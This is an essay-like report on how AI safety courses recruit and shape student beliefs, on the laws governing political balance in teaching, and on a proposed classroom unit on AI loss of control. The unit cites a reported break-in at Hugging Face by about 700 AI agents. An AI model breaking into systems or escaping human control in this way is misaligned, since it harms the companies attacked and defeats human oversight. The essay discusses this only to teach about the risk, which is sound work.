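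The organisers replied that independence from effective altruism had not really been the goal, and that they should have worded the announcement better. They also conceded that they had relied too much on Toby Ord and Nick Bostrom, although the first week's readings did include part of a paper criticising Ord's approach. But the commenter was right that recruiting narrows a course, since an organiser who wants students to pursue a particular career has less reason to include readings that might put them off it.

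### What the career figures can show

BlueDot Impact claims on its website that 25 per cent of graduates "land impactful roles within six months". In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters objects that BlueDot does not define an impactful role, give the number of graduates or explain its method. Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety and has no stake in the programmes.

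BlueDot's 2022 alignment course offered places to 342 of 450 applicants. Staff estimated that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety at the time. Two years later, after searching online and surveying former participants, staff counted 123 (36 per cent) who were working on it roughly full-time.

Most of that rise says little about the course's power to persuade. Of the 105 people who had entered the field, 85 had already wanted to before they started. The other 20 had expressed no interest, and staff believed that most of them would not be in AI safety without the course. On BlueDot's own reckoning, then, the share of participants whom the course brought into the field was at most about

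20 ÷ 342 ≈ 6 per cent,

though it may have helped many of the 85 get there sooner. Even 6 per cent could be too high. ChatGPT came out late in 2022, interest in AI safety grew quickly, and some of the 20 might have found the field anyway.

An organiser could estimate what students would have done without the course by comparing applicants who only just got in with those who only just missed out, since small differences in application scores are mostly noise. Jamie Bernardi, who ran the course, was therefore too pessimistic when, according to Thomas-Walters, he wrote in 2024 that people enrol because they are already interested, so "you'll never know the counterfactual". Thomas-Walters looked at 17 AI safety talent programmes and found that none had published a comparison group of any kind.

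A second unknown is whether somebody equally good would otherwise have taken the job. If so, the programme has changed who works in the field without enlarging it. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish AI safety research programmes in 2026, which suggests that employers may have plenty of junior researchers to choose from.

The research fellowship MATS is franker than most about these limits. It warns that its latest survey overrepresents successful former fellows and that their views on what the fellowship did for them are subjective. In an earlier survey, 30 per cent said they would have taken part without a stipend. As Thomas-Walters notes, people that keen would probably have entered the field anyway.

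Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that its main aim is to help talented people progress faster, and that it can't risk turning away strong applicants at random when AGI may be only a few years off. Thomas-Walters answered this objection by pointing out that the proposed study would use old application scores, so nobody would lose a place. Another commenter pointed out that most of a programme's value may come from its two or three best participants, and a comparison of borderline applicants would miss them.

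Even a perfect study of this kind would not measure whether the students chose well, which a teacher should care about. A course that talked 20 unsuited people into AI safety would score better than one that helped 20 people realise they should stay in nursing.

### Who stays, and who defers?

The most detailed criticism of student groups is *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, by a former president of Columbia University's effective altruism society. It describes how introductory courses can filter out students who disagree. The courses begin with charity and animals, then move to existential risk, longtermism and AI. People who like the early weeks but doubt the later ones conclude that the group is not for them, and those who remain run the next course.

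The former president once asked five participants in the last session which problem was most pressing. Two chose global health, one climate change and two AI safety. The former president urged the two who chose AI safety to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses. The other three got no follow-up, so the group became more uniform without anyone needing to argue with them.

Students can also adopt a view out of deference to the people around them. Three months after discovering effective altruism, the same student had about thirty one-to-one conversations at a conference in San Francisco and then went to a retreat. Nearly everyone there said that AI safety mattered most. The student knew too little to object, had no time to look anything up, and went home convinced. Afterwards, people in the movement welcomed this view without asking for reasons, but expected reasons from anyone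 who doubted it. The student reconsidered only after several months and after reading some published criticisms of the movement.

This account comes from one person, who admits to writing it in anger. But it fits what Hess and McAvoy found in high schools, where 23 per cent of students thought they would probably adopt a view their teacher expressed. These students tended to be poorer and to know less about politics. Most people at their first AI safety retreat likewise know less about the subject than the people they talk to there.

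The former president goes too far in arguing that something has probably gone wrong if a person with no background in AI finishes an introductory course believing AI safety is the most important problem. The two participants who chose global health may not have known much medicine either. Everyone defers to experts on most subjects, which is reasonable when the experts agree. On an open question, a newcomer who defers should at least know that other experts would have told them something different.

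Some people inside the movement shared these concerns. The first person to reply to the post had also felt pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of AI risk, and thought it was hard for a group to seek the truth while trying to change the world, because people who expect the world to end soon will see a dissenter as useless or even harmful. It is also easier to count new AI safety researchers than people who have thought carefully and reached their own conclusions. This commenter proposed making AI safety a separate movement. Another objected that people who reach AI safety through effective altruism's principles belong in effective altruism, and that the movement's early attention to AI reflects well on its methods.

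Organisers also defend retreats by saying that people rarely get several free days to think about how they want to live, or meet anyone who has acted on unusual ideas. The body that supports effective altruism groups at universities presents prospective organisers with counterarguments in interviews. It says it most often turns groups down because their organisers agree with the ideas but don't understand them. This is a good test for organisers, but it doesn't help a newcomer at a retreat who has heard only one side.

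As a remedy, the former president suggests that experienced members ask why when a newcomer says AI safety is the most important problem. They could ask in the same friendly tone they would use with a sceptic. The group might lose a recruit by asking, but that possibility is also a reason to think the question is worth asking.

### Money from worried donors

Anchorage Daily News' *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023) reported that the foundation Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on preparing people to work against rogue AI. Its university fellowship paid some leaders of these student groups up to $80,000 a year, plus up to $100,000 for their groups' expenses. Few student societies have that much money, and there was no comparable fund for students who thought the danger was exaggerated.

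At Stanford, Gabriel Mukobi announced a new AI alignment group that would recruit broadly and "funnel" the most promising students upwards. The group's student-led seminar counted for course credit. To protect the group's reputation, Mukobi planned to "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". This may have spared the group some embarrassment, but it also kept away the people best able to tell students what was wrong with the readings.

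The case that funding determines what teachers say is weaker. Open Philanthropy gave over $1.5 million to an existential risk initiative run by two Stanford teachers, Steve Luby and Paul Edwards. Luby found the arguments about AI persuasive and rearranged the AI lessons in their joint class to emphasize imminent risks, but Edwards considered climate change the bigger threat. He said "Not happening" when asked whether AI could seize all the computers it would need to end humanity.

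Funding probably has more influence on which courses exist and who has time to run them. A student who is given a salary and a free curriculum can start a reading group in a week, while a sceptical student would have to write a syllabus between classes. Most of the available reading lists can therefore lean the same way even if no donor alters any of them.

Critics outside the movement care most about what it displaces. Timnit Gebru, who formerly co-led Google's ethical AI team, said that "the conversation is just hijacked". Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy replied that harms such as algorithmic racism also deserve a robust response and have the same root, AI systems that don't behave as their programmers intended. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that hearing about extinction does not stop people worrying about present harms. But someone who works full-time on one of these problems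 has little time left for the other, even if they worry about both.

### Don't medical schools recruit too?

A recruiting course could be compared with a medical school, which exists to produce doctors, but public health training may be a closer comparison because it prepares people to prevent outbreaks that may never happen. Levine compared Open Philanthropy's spending on AI with its work on pandemics, a risk people also considered theoretical until the coronavirus came.

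The comparison with medical school shows that vocational training is not wrong in itself. But medical students have already decided that disease is worth treating, and nobody seriously disputes it. An introductory alignment course may be where a student first considers whether AI threatens humanity. If an eight-week course both introduces that question and selects people who give one answer to it, students have a reason to give that answer before they have thought it through.

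Hardly anyone minds that a seminary trains people for the clergy, since applicants know this, but people would object if a university's introductory religion course offered believing students grants and meetings with bishops. An advanced technical course for people who want to work in AI safety is like the seminary and can recruit openly. An introductory course should keep teaching about the risk separate from recruitment, for example by holding an optional careers session a few weeks after the last class. Staff could still answer any student who asks about jobs before then.

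### Fear and large decisions

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist whose firm AI Fund invests in the education company Kira Learning, argues in *Exaggerated fear of AI is causing real harm* that talk of extinction hurts students. High school students taking Kira's courses said they were apprehensive about AI because they had heard it might lead to human extinction, and they didn't want to be part of that. Ng worries that fear is driving them away from careers that would suit them.

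Ng has a financial interest in students' enthusiasm for AI, and gives no figures. The students' reaction might also be reasonable. Refusing to help build something you think could kill everyone is an ordinary moral choice, and it is a loss only if the danger is exaggerated or if those students would have made AI safer. But a teenager who gives up computing because of a claim heard second-hand has made a big decision on very little information. A course that explained the claim properly could help that student, whatever they then decided.

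Leaving extinction out of a course would not spare students from fear either. The students who told dvd they expected to starve were thinking of job losses, not extinction. Organisers who already survey participants could ask whether worry about AI is affecting their sleep or studies, and tell facilitators what to do if somebody says yes.

It is an open question when AI will surpass human experts, but urgency still puts pressure on students. If AGI is three years away, finishing a four-year degree can seem pointless, and so can spending a month checking the argument. A student who leaves university because of a short forecast is also betting that their work in those few years will matter and that an employer will hire them without a degree. If the forecast is wrong, they may have to earn a living for decades without one.

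Smaller steps are easier to reverse. A student could try a summer project, or take a year's leave if the university will hold their place. For people with jobs, BlueDot offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to leave work and move into the field. The money makes the move safer, but it could also tempt someone who hasn't thought it over. Before accepting, an applicant would do well to talk to somebody who doesn't count career changes as successes.

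### Warnings and false alarms

People who believe that a disaster is coming may feel that silence would be wrong, and they have a point. If *p* is the probability that a warning is right, *B* the harm that people avoid by heeding a true warning, and *C* the harm that a false one does, then warning is worthwhile when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

If a warning would do 99 times as much good when the danger is real as it would do harm when the danger is not, it is justified at any probability of danger above 1 per cent. This is why people leave a building when the fire alarm rings, even though most alarms are false.

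The formula supports telling students about AI risk, because this takes only an hour of class time. It gives much less support to urging a student to change career. In that case, *B* is only the difference that the student's work would make, which could be very small, while *C* may be years of the student's life. No student's decision determines whether humanity survives, so it would be a mistake to weigh humanity's survival against one person's degree.

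The formula also omits the harm done by false alarms. People who rearranged their lives around a failed forecast of disaster may ignore the next warning, even if it is better founded. If a teacher predicts catastrophe by a particular year and is wrong, students may lose trust in other people who warn of the risk as well as in the teacher.

Students also can't judge a warning by how many people repeat it. Lichtenberg notes that Jacob Coxon's resignation post had a far larger audience than similar posts by Jan Leike on leaving OpenAI in 2024 (6.1 million views) and Mrinank Sharma on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 (about one million). The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call it an "availability cascade" when a belief comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's larger audience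 doesn't make him more likely to be right than Sharma. The same caution applies at a retreat, where the views of thirty people who have all been listening to one another are not independent.

A doctor who finds something worrying on a scan has to tell the patient about it and explain how uncertain the finding is, but the patient decides whether to have an operation. Teachers who are afraid of AI can treat students the same way. They owe students an honest account of the danger and, if asked, of what they have done about it themselves. What a student should give up because of it depends on their talents, debts, family and hopes, which the teacher usually knows very little about.

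## What do the law and earlier disputes over nuclear and climate teaching say?

American schools had a similar problem in the 1980s, when some teachers wanted to warn pupils about nuclear war. The danger was better established than AI catastrophe is now, since nobody doubted that the weapons existed or what they could do. But people disagreed about the remedy, and many who promoted the lessons also supported a nuclear freeze, meaning an end to the testing, production and further deployment of nuclear weapons.

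### Nuclear war in American schools

Campaigners brought the subject into schools, though not all of them promoted a policy. In April 1982, Education Week reported that Ground Zero, a Washington group that said it took no position on nuclear weapons, was planning a week of public discussions. The National Education Association (NEA), a large teachers' union, endorsed the plan. *The Scandal of Peace Education*, a hostile account in Commentary, dates the freeze movement's own lessons to that autumn, when the movement's educators began writing curriculum guides with foundation money.

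Supporters had a good case for teaching about nuclear weapons. Wilson (1983), in *The Schools Must Teach Nuclear-Weapons Issues*, argued that public schools should prepare citizens to judge public questions. When California considered adding more nuclear studies, a state official told Education Week that removing everything controversial would leave "a pretty insipid curriculum". But neither argument is a reason for a teacher to recommend a nuclear freeze.

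Much of the criticism was directed at *Choices* (1983), a ten-lesson unit for junior high schools that the National Education Association produced with its Massachusetts affiliate and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. Pupils learned about the arms race, the effects of nuclear weapons and new ways for nations to resolve conflicts, and also examined how they handled their own quarrels.

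The American Federation of Teachers, a rival union, warned in a resolution that critics considered *Choices* and other NEA materials "seriously biased". *Indoctrinating Children with Fear and Pacifism*, on the website of the conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly, went further, accusing the unit of using psychological techniques to change children's minds about defence. It guessed that 2,000 classrooms used the unit, and complained that one set of materials gave Pinochet's Chile as its example of repression and left out the Soviet bloc. Anyone could check the complaint about Chile by reading the materials, but checking the accusation about psychological techniques required evidence from pupils.

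The critics' best evidence was the NEA's own programme for 1984–85, quoted in *The Radical Agenda of the NEA* on the same website. The union supported a nuclear freeze and wanted courses for all ages that would "show the effects of nuclear weaponry and demonstrate strategies for disarmament". If it had wanted pupils to judge for themselves, it would also have mentioned deterrence, the main argument for keeping the weapons. But the programme doesn't show what teachers did with the ten lessons.

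The NEA shared the worry that material about nuclear war could frighten children. *Educators Issue 'Parent Advisory' On Post-Nuclear-War TV Program* (Currence, 1983) reported that the union had issued its first ever warning to parents about a television programme, a drama showing a nuclear attack. A defender of the lessons told the Los Angeles Times (1985) that half of American high school students were deeply concerned about nuclear war, whereas a similar study in 1974 had found that only 7 per cent of teenage boys worried about it. In a 1980 Harvard study, 40 per cent of pupils had thought about nuclear war before they were 12.

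The Harvard study came before the freeze movement's lessons, so those lessons can't have caused the fear it found. But general surveys of pupils can't show whether the lessons later increased or reduced fear, or what pupils learned from them. Finding out would require comparing similar classes with and without the lessons. The claim that talk of extinction harms today's students lacks the same kind of evidence.

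### Britain's law on political balance

British critics made similar charges against peace studies, which they saw as a way of teaching children to favour nuclear disarmament. In May 1986 one of these critics, Baroness Cox, led a group of peers in amending an education bill to require schools to handle politically contentious material in a balanced way. The government accepted the principle in June.

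The resulting law does not mention nuclear weapons or peace studies, so it has outlasted that dispute. Its best-known test was about climate teaching.

### Al Gore's film in court

In 2007 the government sent state secondary schools a copy of *An Inconvenient Truth*, in which the former US vice-president Al Gore warns about global warming. Stuart Dimmock, a school governor with two sons at state school, asked the High Court to declare this unlawful. The judgment, Burton's *Dimmock v Secretary of State for Education & Skills* (2007), explains what the law means by "partisan" and "balanced".

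The government conceded that the film promoted political views, because Gore calls for expensive public action as well as describing the science. Burton took "partisan" to mean one-sided. He found it useful to look for four signs, which Dimmock's barrister had suggested:

- The material treats disputed premises as obvious, or misuses scientific data.
- Pupils have no way to test whether it is reliable.
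- It glorifies its own side and demonises opponents.
- It assumes certain consequences, then tells viewers that doing right requires a particular action.

A lecturer who says "AI will kill us all, so decent people support a pause" shows the first and fourth signs in one sentence.

Burton held that a teacher may *present* one-sided material but may not *promote* its views, since otherwise a history teacher could never show a Nazi propaganda film. He also rejected the argument that balance means equal time for each side. He read "balanced" as "nothing more than fair and dispassionate", so a teacher could deal very briefly with the theory that the moon is made of green cheese. Teachers also don't have to stay neutral between most of the world's scientists and a few dissenters.

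Burton accepted that the film was broadly accurate about the causes and likely effects of climate change, but thought Gore had gone beyond the evidence on nine points. He put "errors" in inverted commas because he was comparing the film with reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the government's expert evidence, not ruling on the science himself.

| What the film says or implies | What Burton concluded |
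|---|---|
| Melting ice will soon raise the sea by up to 7 metres | This would take millennia |
| Pacific islanders have had to evacuate to New Zealand | There was no evidence of this |
| The ocean current that warms western Europe could shut down | This is very unlikely, though it may slow |
| Carbon dioxide and temperature fit exactly over 650,000 years | They are connected, but Gore's two graphs don't prove his claim |
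| Global warming is removing Kilimanjaro's snow | Scientists could not establish that people were the main cause |
| Global warming dried up Lake Chad | Population growth, overgrazing and regional climate are likelier causes |
| Global warming caused Hurricane Katrina's devastation | There was too little evidence |
| Polar bears are drowning as they swim in search of ice | The only study found had four bears drowned by a storm |
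| Global warming and other factors are bleaching coral reefs | It is hard to separate warming from overfishing and pollution |

Most of these points make a real danger seem closer or more certain than it is. On sea level, Gore was right about how much water the ice would release but left out how long it would take. A teacher who says that AI "could wipe us out", without giving a date or a probability, similarly leaves students to guess both.

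The film's guidance note for teachers was available only online and did not deal adequately with any of the nine points. It suggested asking pupils why politicians might have "wanted to ignore" climate change and what pressure people could put on them. Its list of possible guest speakers included only organisations that agreed with Gore.

During the case, the government rewrote the note and agreed to send every school a paper copy. In the new version, it corrected or questioned all nine points, dropped the question about putting pressure on politicians, and balanced the list of speakers. It also warned teachers that the film was partisan and that they must not promote the film's political views. With those changes, Burton allowed the distribution to go ahead. He added that the government would have broken the law if Dimmock had not brought the case.

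So the same film could be lawful or unlawful depending on the notes that came with it. That is sensible as law, but nobody tested whether the notes changed what pupils took from the film. In Koehler's experiments, vivid comments misled people who had the exact figures in front of them, which is a reason to doubt that a written correction fully makes up for a dramatic scene.

### England's rules today

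The 1986 provisions are now sections 406 and 407 of the *Education Act 1996*. Under section 406, schools must forbid the promotion of partisan political views in any subject. Under section 407, they must take reasonable steps to give pupils a balanced presentation of opposing views when political issues come up, including in clubs and on trips that the school organises. Private schools and academies have equivalent duties under other rules.

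These duties still apply. Gould (2026) restated them in *Schools* in January as an education minister. Tes' *Antisemitism review* (2026) reports that the government said in October it would strengthen its guidance on the duties after a review of antisemitism in schools. Tes' *Tories plan teacher impartiality training amid ‘brainwashing’ fears* (2026) reports that the opposition wants to go further, with tougher rules and compulsory training.

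The government's existing guidance, *Political impartiality in schools*, updated in March 2025, separates facts from remedies much as Burton did. The science of climate change is not a political issue, but what to do about it may be. Teachers may share political opinions but should generally avoid doing so unless they are confident that they won't be promoting them. They may explain how pupils can get involved in politics outside school but should not suggest joining a particular campaign group or protest. A visiting group may not ask pupils to sign a petition during the session.

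The guidance wrongly attributes a definition of "political views" to the *Dimmock* court. Burton said he had no need to define "political" because the government had already conceded the point. The case is therefore little help in deciding when a frightening forecast about AI becomes political.

Burton said that sections 406 and 407 are not concerned with scientific disputes. A physics teacher who told a class that AI would probably cause human extinction might therefore break neither section. Under the epistemic criterion, the teacher would still be wrong to say this, because the question is open. If the teacher then used the forecast to argue for a pause, any exaggeration in it would matter legally, as Gore's exaggerations did.

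### What may American professors argue?

The standards of the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) give lecturers much more freedom. They are not law, though a university can make them binding by writing them into its contracts or rules. In its *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*, the AAUP asks teachers not to introduce "controversial matter which has no relation to their subject". In a comment added in 1970, it explains that it meant to stop teachers from persistently bringing in irrelevant material, not to discourage controversy.

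The AAUP's *Freedom in the Classroom* (2007) says that lecturers indoctrinate if they insist that a professionally disputed claim is true and don't let students contest it. Arguing hard for a disputed claim is not indoctrination if students are free to attack it. For example, an economist may tell a class that markets are the best route to growth in poor countries. The AAUP treats both neutrality and advocacy as legitimate styles of teaching.

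It is also sceptical of demands for balance, since any subject has endless rival perspectives. It says a course lacks balance only if it leaves out something essential by the standards of the discipline. That test works well for a biologist with an eccentric theory of AIDS, who may have to teach the dominant view too. It is less useful for AI catastrophe, which involves computer science, economics and politics, so no single discipline's standards determine which critics are essential.

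The AAUP also argues that a lecturer who assigns a book no more endorses it than a library that buys it. That is fair for one book, but less convincing when every item on a reading list supports the same conclusion, because students can reasonably infer what the lecturer thinks.

The National Association of Scholars criticized the AAUP's report in *A Response to the AAUP's Report, "Freedom in the Classroom"*, which describes professors bringing their politics into class as a widespread practice. According to the AAUP's *Controversy in the Classroom*, a group called Students for Academic Freedom had already cited the AAUP's own clause on controversial matter in advertisements that urged students to report lecturers who tried to impose political opinions.

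### Ohio and Florida

Section 3345.0217 of the Ohio Revised Code, part of Ohio's Senate Bill 1, requires each public university to adopt and enforce a policy under which faculty let students reach their own conclusions on controversial matters and "shall not seek to indoctrinate any social, political, or religious point of view". The section doesn't define "indoctrinate". Students and other faculty can complain about violations, and the legislature can cut the funding of a university that doesn't comply.

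The law defines a controversial belief or policy as one that is "the subject of political controversy". This is close to the behavioural criterion, which depends only on whether people disagree. The law's examples include climate *policies* rather than climate science, but the definition doesn't exclude factual claims. Politicians are now arguing over the claim that AI could kill everyone, so it probably counts as controversial in Ohio too.

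The section makes an important exception for classroom instruction, discussion or debate, as long as faculty let students express a range of views. On a generous reading, this makes Ohio's rule almost the same as the AAUP's. But a nervous lecturer may not want to rely on that reading, especially when one complaint can start an investigation.

The law took effect on 27 June 2025 (Payne, 2026, *Different views of Ohio's anti-DEI law one year in*). *Back to School* (Smith, 2026), written for the American Civil Liberties Union of Ohio, which opposed the law, counts 2026–27 as the law's second full academic year. A federal judge ruled against a professor's challenge in July, according to The College Fix's *Judge again upholds Ohio’s anti-DEI law* (2026). That case was about diversity programmes, so it offers little guidance on what lecturers may argue in class.

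Florida lost a more important case the same month, over its "Stop WOKE Act", which bars public universities from promoting certain ideas about race and sex in their teaching. The state argued that lectures at public universities are government speech, which the First Amendment does not protect (Reichman, *US Appeals Court Strikes Down Florida’s “Stop WOKE Act”*, 2026). The appeals court rejected this argument by two votes to one. It called the state's position "a breathtaking assertion of power to ban unpopular ideas from public discourse" (CBS News, *Federal court blocks Florida law that bans "woke" instruction in public universities*, 2026).

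Reichman's headline slightly overstates the result. Roher (2026) reports in *Federal court halts Florida law banning ‘woke’ instruction in universities* that the court kept a preliminary injunction in place, which stops the state from enforcing the law while the case continues. The law has nothing to do with AI, but if courts accepted the state's argument that lectures are government speech, a state that wanted faster AI development could forbid its professors to argue for a pause. Ohio is under a different appeals court, which doesn't have to follow the Florida ruling.

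### A lecturer who argues for a pause

Suppose a lecturer thinks governments should pause development of the most advanced AI and spends a class arguing for a pause. The students may object, and the lecturer marks their essays fairly.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Is the class allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Sections 406 and 407, and equivalent duties | Schools in England | No, because the teacher is promoting a partisan political view |
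| AAUP standards | Universities that adopt them | Yes, if a pause is relevant to the course |
| Ohio's Senate Bill 1 | Ohio's public universities | Probably, because students can disagree |
| Florida's "Stop WOKE Act" | Florida's public universities, if the courts ever allow it | Yes, because the law does not cover AI |

An English schoolteacher could still teach a lesson on pausing AI development by presenting serious arguments for and against it and endorsing neither side. The teacher could also lawfully show a campaign film if they told pupils it was one-sided and discussed the other views.

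Suppose the lecturer gives extra marks to students who join a march for a pause. An English school could not allow this even if no marks were given. In Ohio, the extra marks would probably break the university's promise not to encourage students to express a political stance publicly. The AAUP's definition of indoctrination applies less clearly, since students could march without believing in the cause, but rewarding them for marching is hard to reconcile with the independence of mind that the AAUP says universities should develop.

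Outside class, the same lecturer could sign an open letter calling for a pause. The 1940 statement says that universities should not discipline professors for speaking as citizens, though professors should try to make clear that they aren't speaking for their university.

### Courses the rules don't reach

According to the government's summary, the English guidance *Political impartiality in schools* does not cover universities or further education colleges. Ohio's law applies only to state institutions, so it would not bind private universities like Harvard, MIT, Princeton or Stanford even if they were in Ohio. Its rule on indoctrination refers to faculty and staff, so it probably doesn't cover a student-run reading group at a public university.

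None of these rules binds a private online course such as BlueDot's. But if an English school invited the charity to give a talk, the school would be responsible for what pupils heard. It could ask the speaker to leave out the case for a pause, or arrange a later lesson on the opposing views.

The law therefore puts the tightest limits on the teachers least likely to run an alignment course. In courses run by charities and student societies, participants who think the teaching is one-sided can only complain to the organisers or leave.

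## What would a fair unit on AI catastrophe look like?

The unit below is for about 24 newcomers, such as first-year students or members of an evening reading group. They spend two 90-minute sessions considering how likely advanced AI is to escape human control. The unit leaves out what governments should do about it, because three hours is too short for both questions. Nobody has tried the whole unit, though researchers have tested some of its parts.

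### The question and the poll

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also counts cases in which people passively hand over control. The unit leaves out these passive cases because they depend on different evidence, but the teacher should mention that some experts find them more plausible than the cases the unit covers.

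Students answer four questions anonymously:

1. How likely is it that, by the end of 2050, AI systems will be outside anyone's control and resisting attempts to stop them, and that regaining control will be impossible or extremely costly? Give a percentage. Decimals are fine.
2. What are the lowest and highest percentages you would consider reasonable?
3. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. What do you think the median answer was?
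4. What discovery or event would change your answer to question 1 the most, and what would your new answer be?

The first question measures belief and the second measures confidence. Students answer before they open the readings, near the end of the second session, and four months later. Each student signs with an invented code word so someone outside the course can match the answers without knowing whose they are.

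A class this small can't show whether the unit changes people's estimates. If estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, and a correlation of 0.7 between polls, the margin of error on the average change is about

1.96 × 25 × √(2 × (1 − 0.7)) ÷ √24 ≈ 8 points.

The teacher can still see how many students moved each way and whether their ranges widened. If nearly everyone moved in the same direction, the teacher should look again at the readings.

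### Five readings

1. *The section on loss of control in the International AI Safety Report.* It splits the question into three: whether AI systems will be able to undermine human control, whether they will tend to do so, and whether people will deploy them where they can. Parts of it are out of date. For example, it says that the length of task AI agents can complete has doubled every seven months, but in November METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The teacher should hand out corrections.
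2. *METR's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face break-in.* Students should read about the incident from the people who investigated it.
3. *The opening of an essay on the break-in in Venkatesh Rao's newsletter, Contraptions.* It describes two rival accounts. In one, the agents founded institutions and passed on a primitive culture. In the other, this was an ordinary security failure, with poor isolation and exposed credentials.
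4. *The Problem, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.* This is the case for expecting disaster, from people who believe it.
5. *The sceptics' case, from Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*.* They accept that AI may transform society, as electricity did, but reject the idea of it as something like a separate species. This makes them harder to dismiss than sceptics who think AI doesn't work.

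A teacher who wants to include replies should assign one to the sceptics' essay and one to the worried essay. Adding just *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, as a sixth reading would mean that only the sceptics' essay had a rebuttal.

Both essays are longer than newcomers need, so the teacher should assign extracts and ask one informed person from each side to check them. Students can comment on the readings online beforehand. Barak's students do this at Harvard, and he uses their comments to see what they find confusing.

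### Session one: what has happened?

| Minutes | Activity | Treated as |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | The teacher explains who pays them and which claims the unit treats as settled | Settled |
| 10–25 | The teacher describes the break-ins | Settled |
| 25–45 | Pairs sort four sentences into facts, interpretations and forecasts | Mixed |
| 45–70 | Groups of four estimate the risk in two ways | Open |
| 70–80 | Spare time | |
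| 80–90 | Each student writes down the step in the argument they doubt most, and why | Open |

The teacher presents three claims as fact: AI agents have broken into real companies' systems, developers can't yet reliably check what goals a model has, and nobody has shown that present systems could cause a full loss of control. The Singapore Consensus, published the month after the Hugging Face break-in, supports the third claim by describing the evidence so far as about "specific component capabilities".

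These are the sentences for sorting:

- About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.
- The agents created a primitive culture.
- It was an ordinary security failure.
- More capable agents would have kept their access for good.

The first is a fact and the last is a forecast. Students may want to call the security failure a fact too, because the isolation did fail, but calling the failure "ordinary" is an interpretation.

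For the estimates, each group first asks what would have to happen for AI to escape. A group might give an 80 per cent chance that AI becomes capable enough, a 30 per cent chance that it would then try, and a 20 per cent chance that it would succeed:

0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 4.8%.

The group then asks what would have to go right for people to stay in control. Suppose it lists three independent safeguards, each 90 per cent likely to work. If people need all three, the chance of losing control is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. If any one is enough, the chance is 0.1³, or 0.1 per cent. Doing only the earlier calculation would favour the sceptics, because every extra step lowers the answer. Doing both lets students see that the estimate depends heavily on whether one safeguard can make up for another's failure.

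The spare ten minutes matter because group exercises can overrun. When one did in Barak's course, he had to skip some material and postpone a student experiment, and he moved the material on catastrophic risks to a later date.

### Session two: the best case on each side

| Minutes | Activity |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | The teacher describes expert opinion |
| 10–55 | Groups of four hold a structured academic controversy, with each pair arguing one side and then the other |
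| 55–70 | Each group writes down what it still disagrees about and what evidence would help |
| 70–80 | Students answer the poll again |
| 80–90 | The teacher gives their own view and takes questions |

The two positions are "the chance is at least 10 per cent" and "the chance is below 1 per cent". A student whose own estimate falls between them has to argue for two views they don't hold, which is good practice. The groups don't have to agree on a figure.

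Students have already made their own estimates by the time they hear the experts' figures, so they are less likely to copy them. The teacher could say:

"Experts disagree about whether future AI could escape our control. In 2023, AI researchers who answered one version of a survey question gave a median estimate of a 5 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly bad. That question was not quite about whether AI could escape our control, and the answers varied enormously. Skilled forecasters tend to give lower figures than people who work on the risk, who may know more or may have chosen the work because they were already worried."

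If a student asks for the teacher's view before the second poll, the teacher promises to give it afterwards, so that it doesn't influence the students' answers. After the poll, a sceptical teacher might say, "I'd put it at around 1 per cent, because I think people would notice and cut off the hardware. But I didn't expect the break-ins, and I can't explain why better agents would be easier to stop. If you agree with me, how would you answer that?"

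### The ideological Turing test

A teacher can assess students on an open question by testing whether they understand the view they reject. In Alan Turing's test, a computer tries to pass for a human in conversation. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed an ideological version on Econlib (2011), where a person tries to pass for someone who holds the opposite view. He suggested putting Paul Krugman, a liberal economist, in a chat room with five real libertarians. Libertarian readers would question all six for an hour, then vote on who was pretending.

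Noah Smith objected on the blog Noahpinion (2014) that people could pass by learning stock answers. He compared this to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man follows rules for replying in Chinese without understanding the language.

Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* gives this objection some support. In that study, 902 Americans wrote at least 100 words on why they were Democrats or Republicans, and about half were pretending. Readers could not tell real supporters from fake ones, and writers could not predict how convincing they would be. The two sides may understand each other well, but writing 100 words may be too easy a test. One commenter pointed out that anybody can write "I am a Republican", and that a real test would let readers ask questions.

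In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) found a way to score such tests. They asked 600 people for three reasons on each side of Brexit, COVID-19 vaccination or veganism. Another 1,200 people rated the reasons without knowing who had written them. A reason passed if people who held the view agreed with it about as much as with reasons their own side had written. Pass rates ranged from 54 per cent on vaccines to 71 per cent on veganism.

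Non-vegans were lukewarm even about one another's reasons for eating meat, so only 32 per cent of the vegans' attempts to give such reasons met a fixed standard of "agree", though 71 per cent did as well as reasons from actual non-vegans. People who said they often read about the topic or discussed it with opponents were no more likely to pass, so more reading alone may not teach people to state their opponents' reasons well.

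In the unit's assignment, students write 400 words as someone who holds the position they find less convincing. A chatbot could easily write this part, so they then answer a follow-up question in the same voice, in class and without a chatbot. Finally, they write 400 words giving their own view.

Two outside readers from each side rate the students' statements of that side's position, which are mixed with a few genuine ones. Two readers are too few to decide a grade fairly, so students get the ratings as feedback and the teacher gives the marks.

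The assignment may change students' opinions. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, randomly assigned students to argue for their own side or the opposite side on issues such as abortion. Those who wrote for the opposite side moved towards it, or towards the middle, by 0.91 standard deviations. Two to six weeks later, they were still 0.73 standard deviations from where they had started. Writing for their own side made no detectable difference. Only 52 students were in the writing part of the study, but the effect was large.

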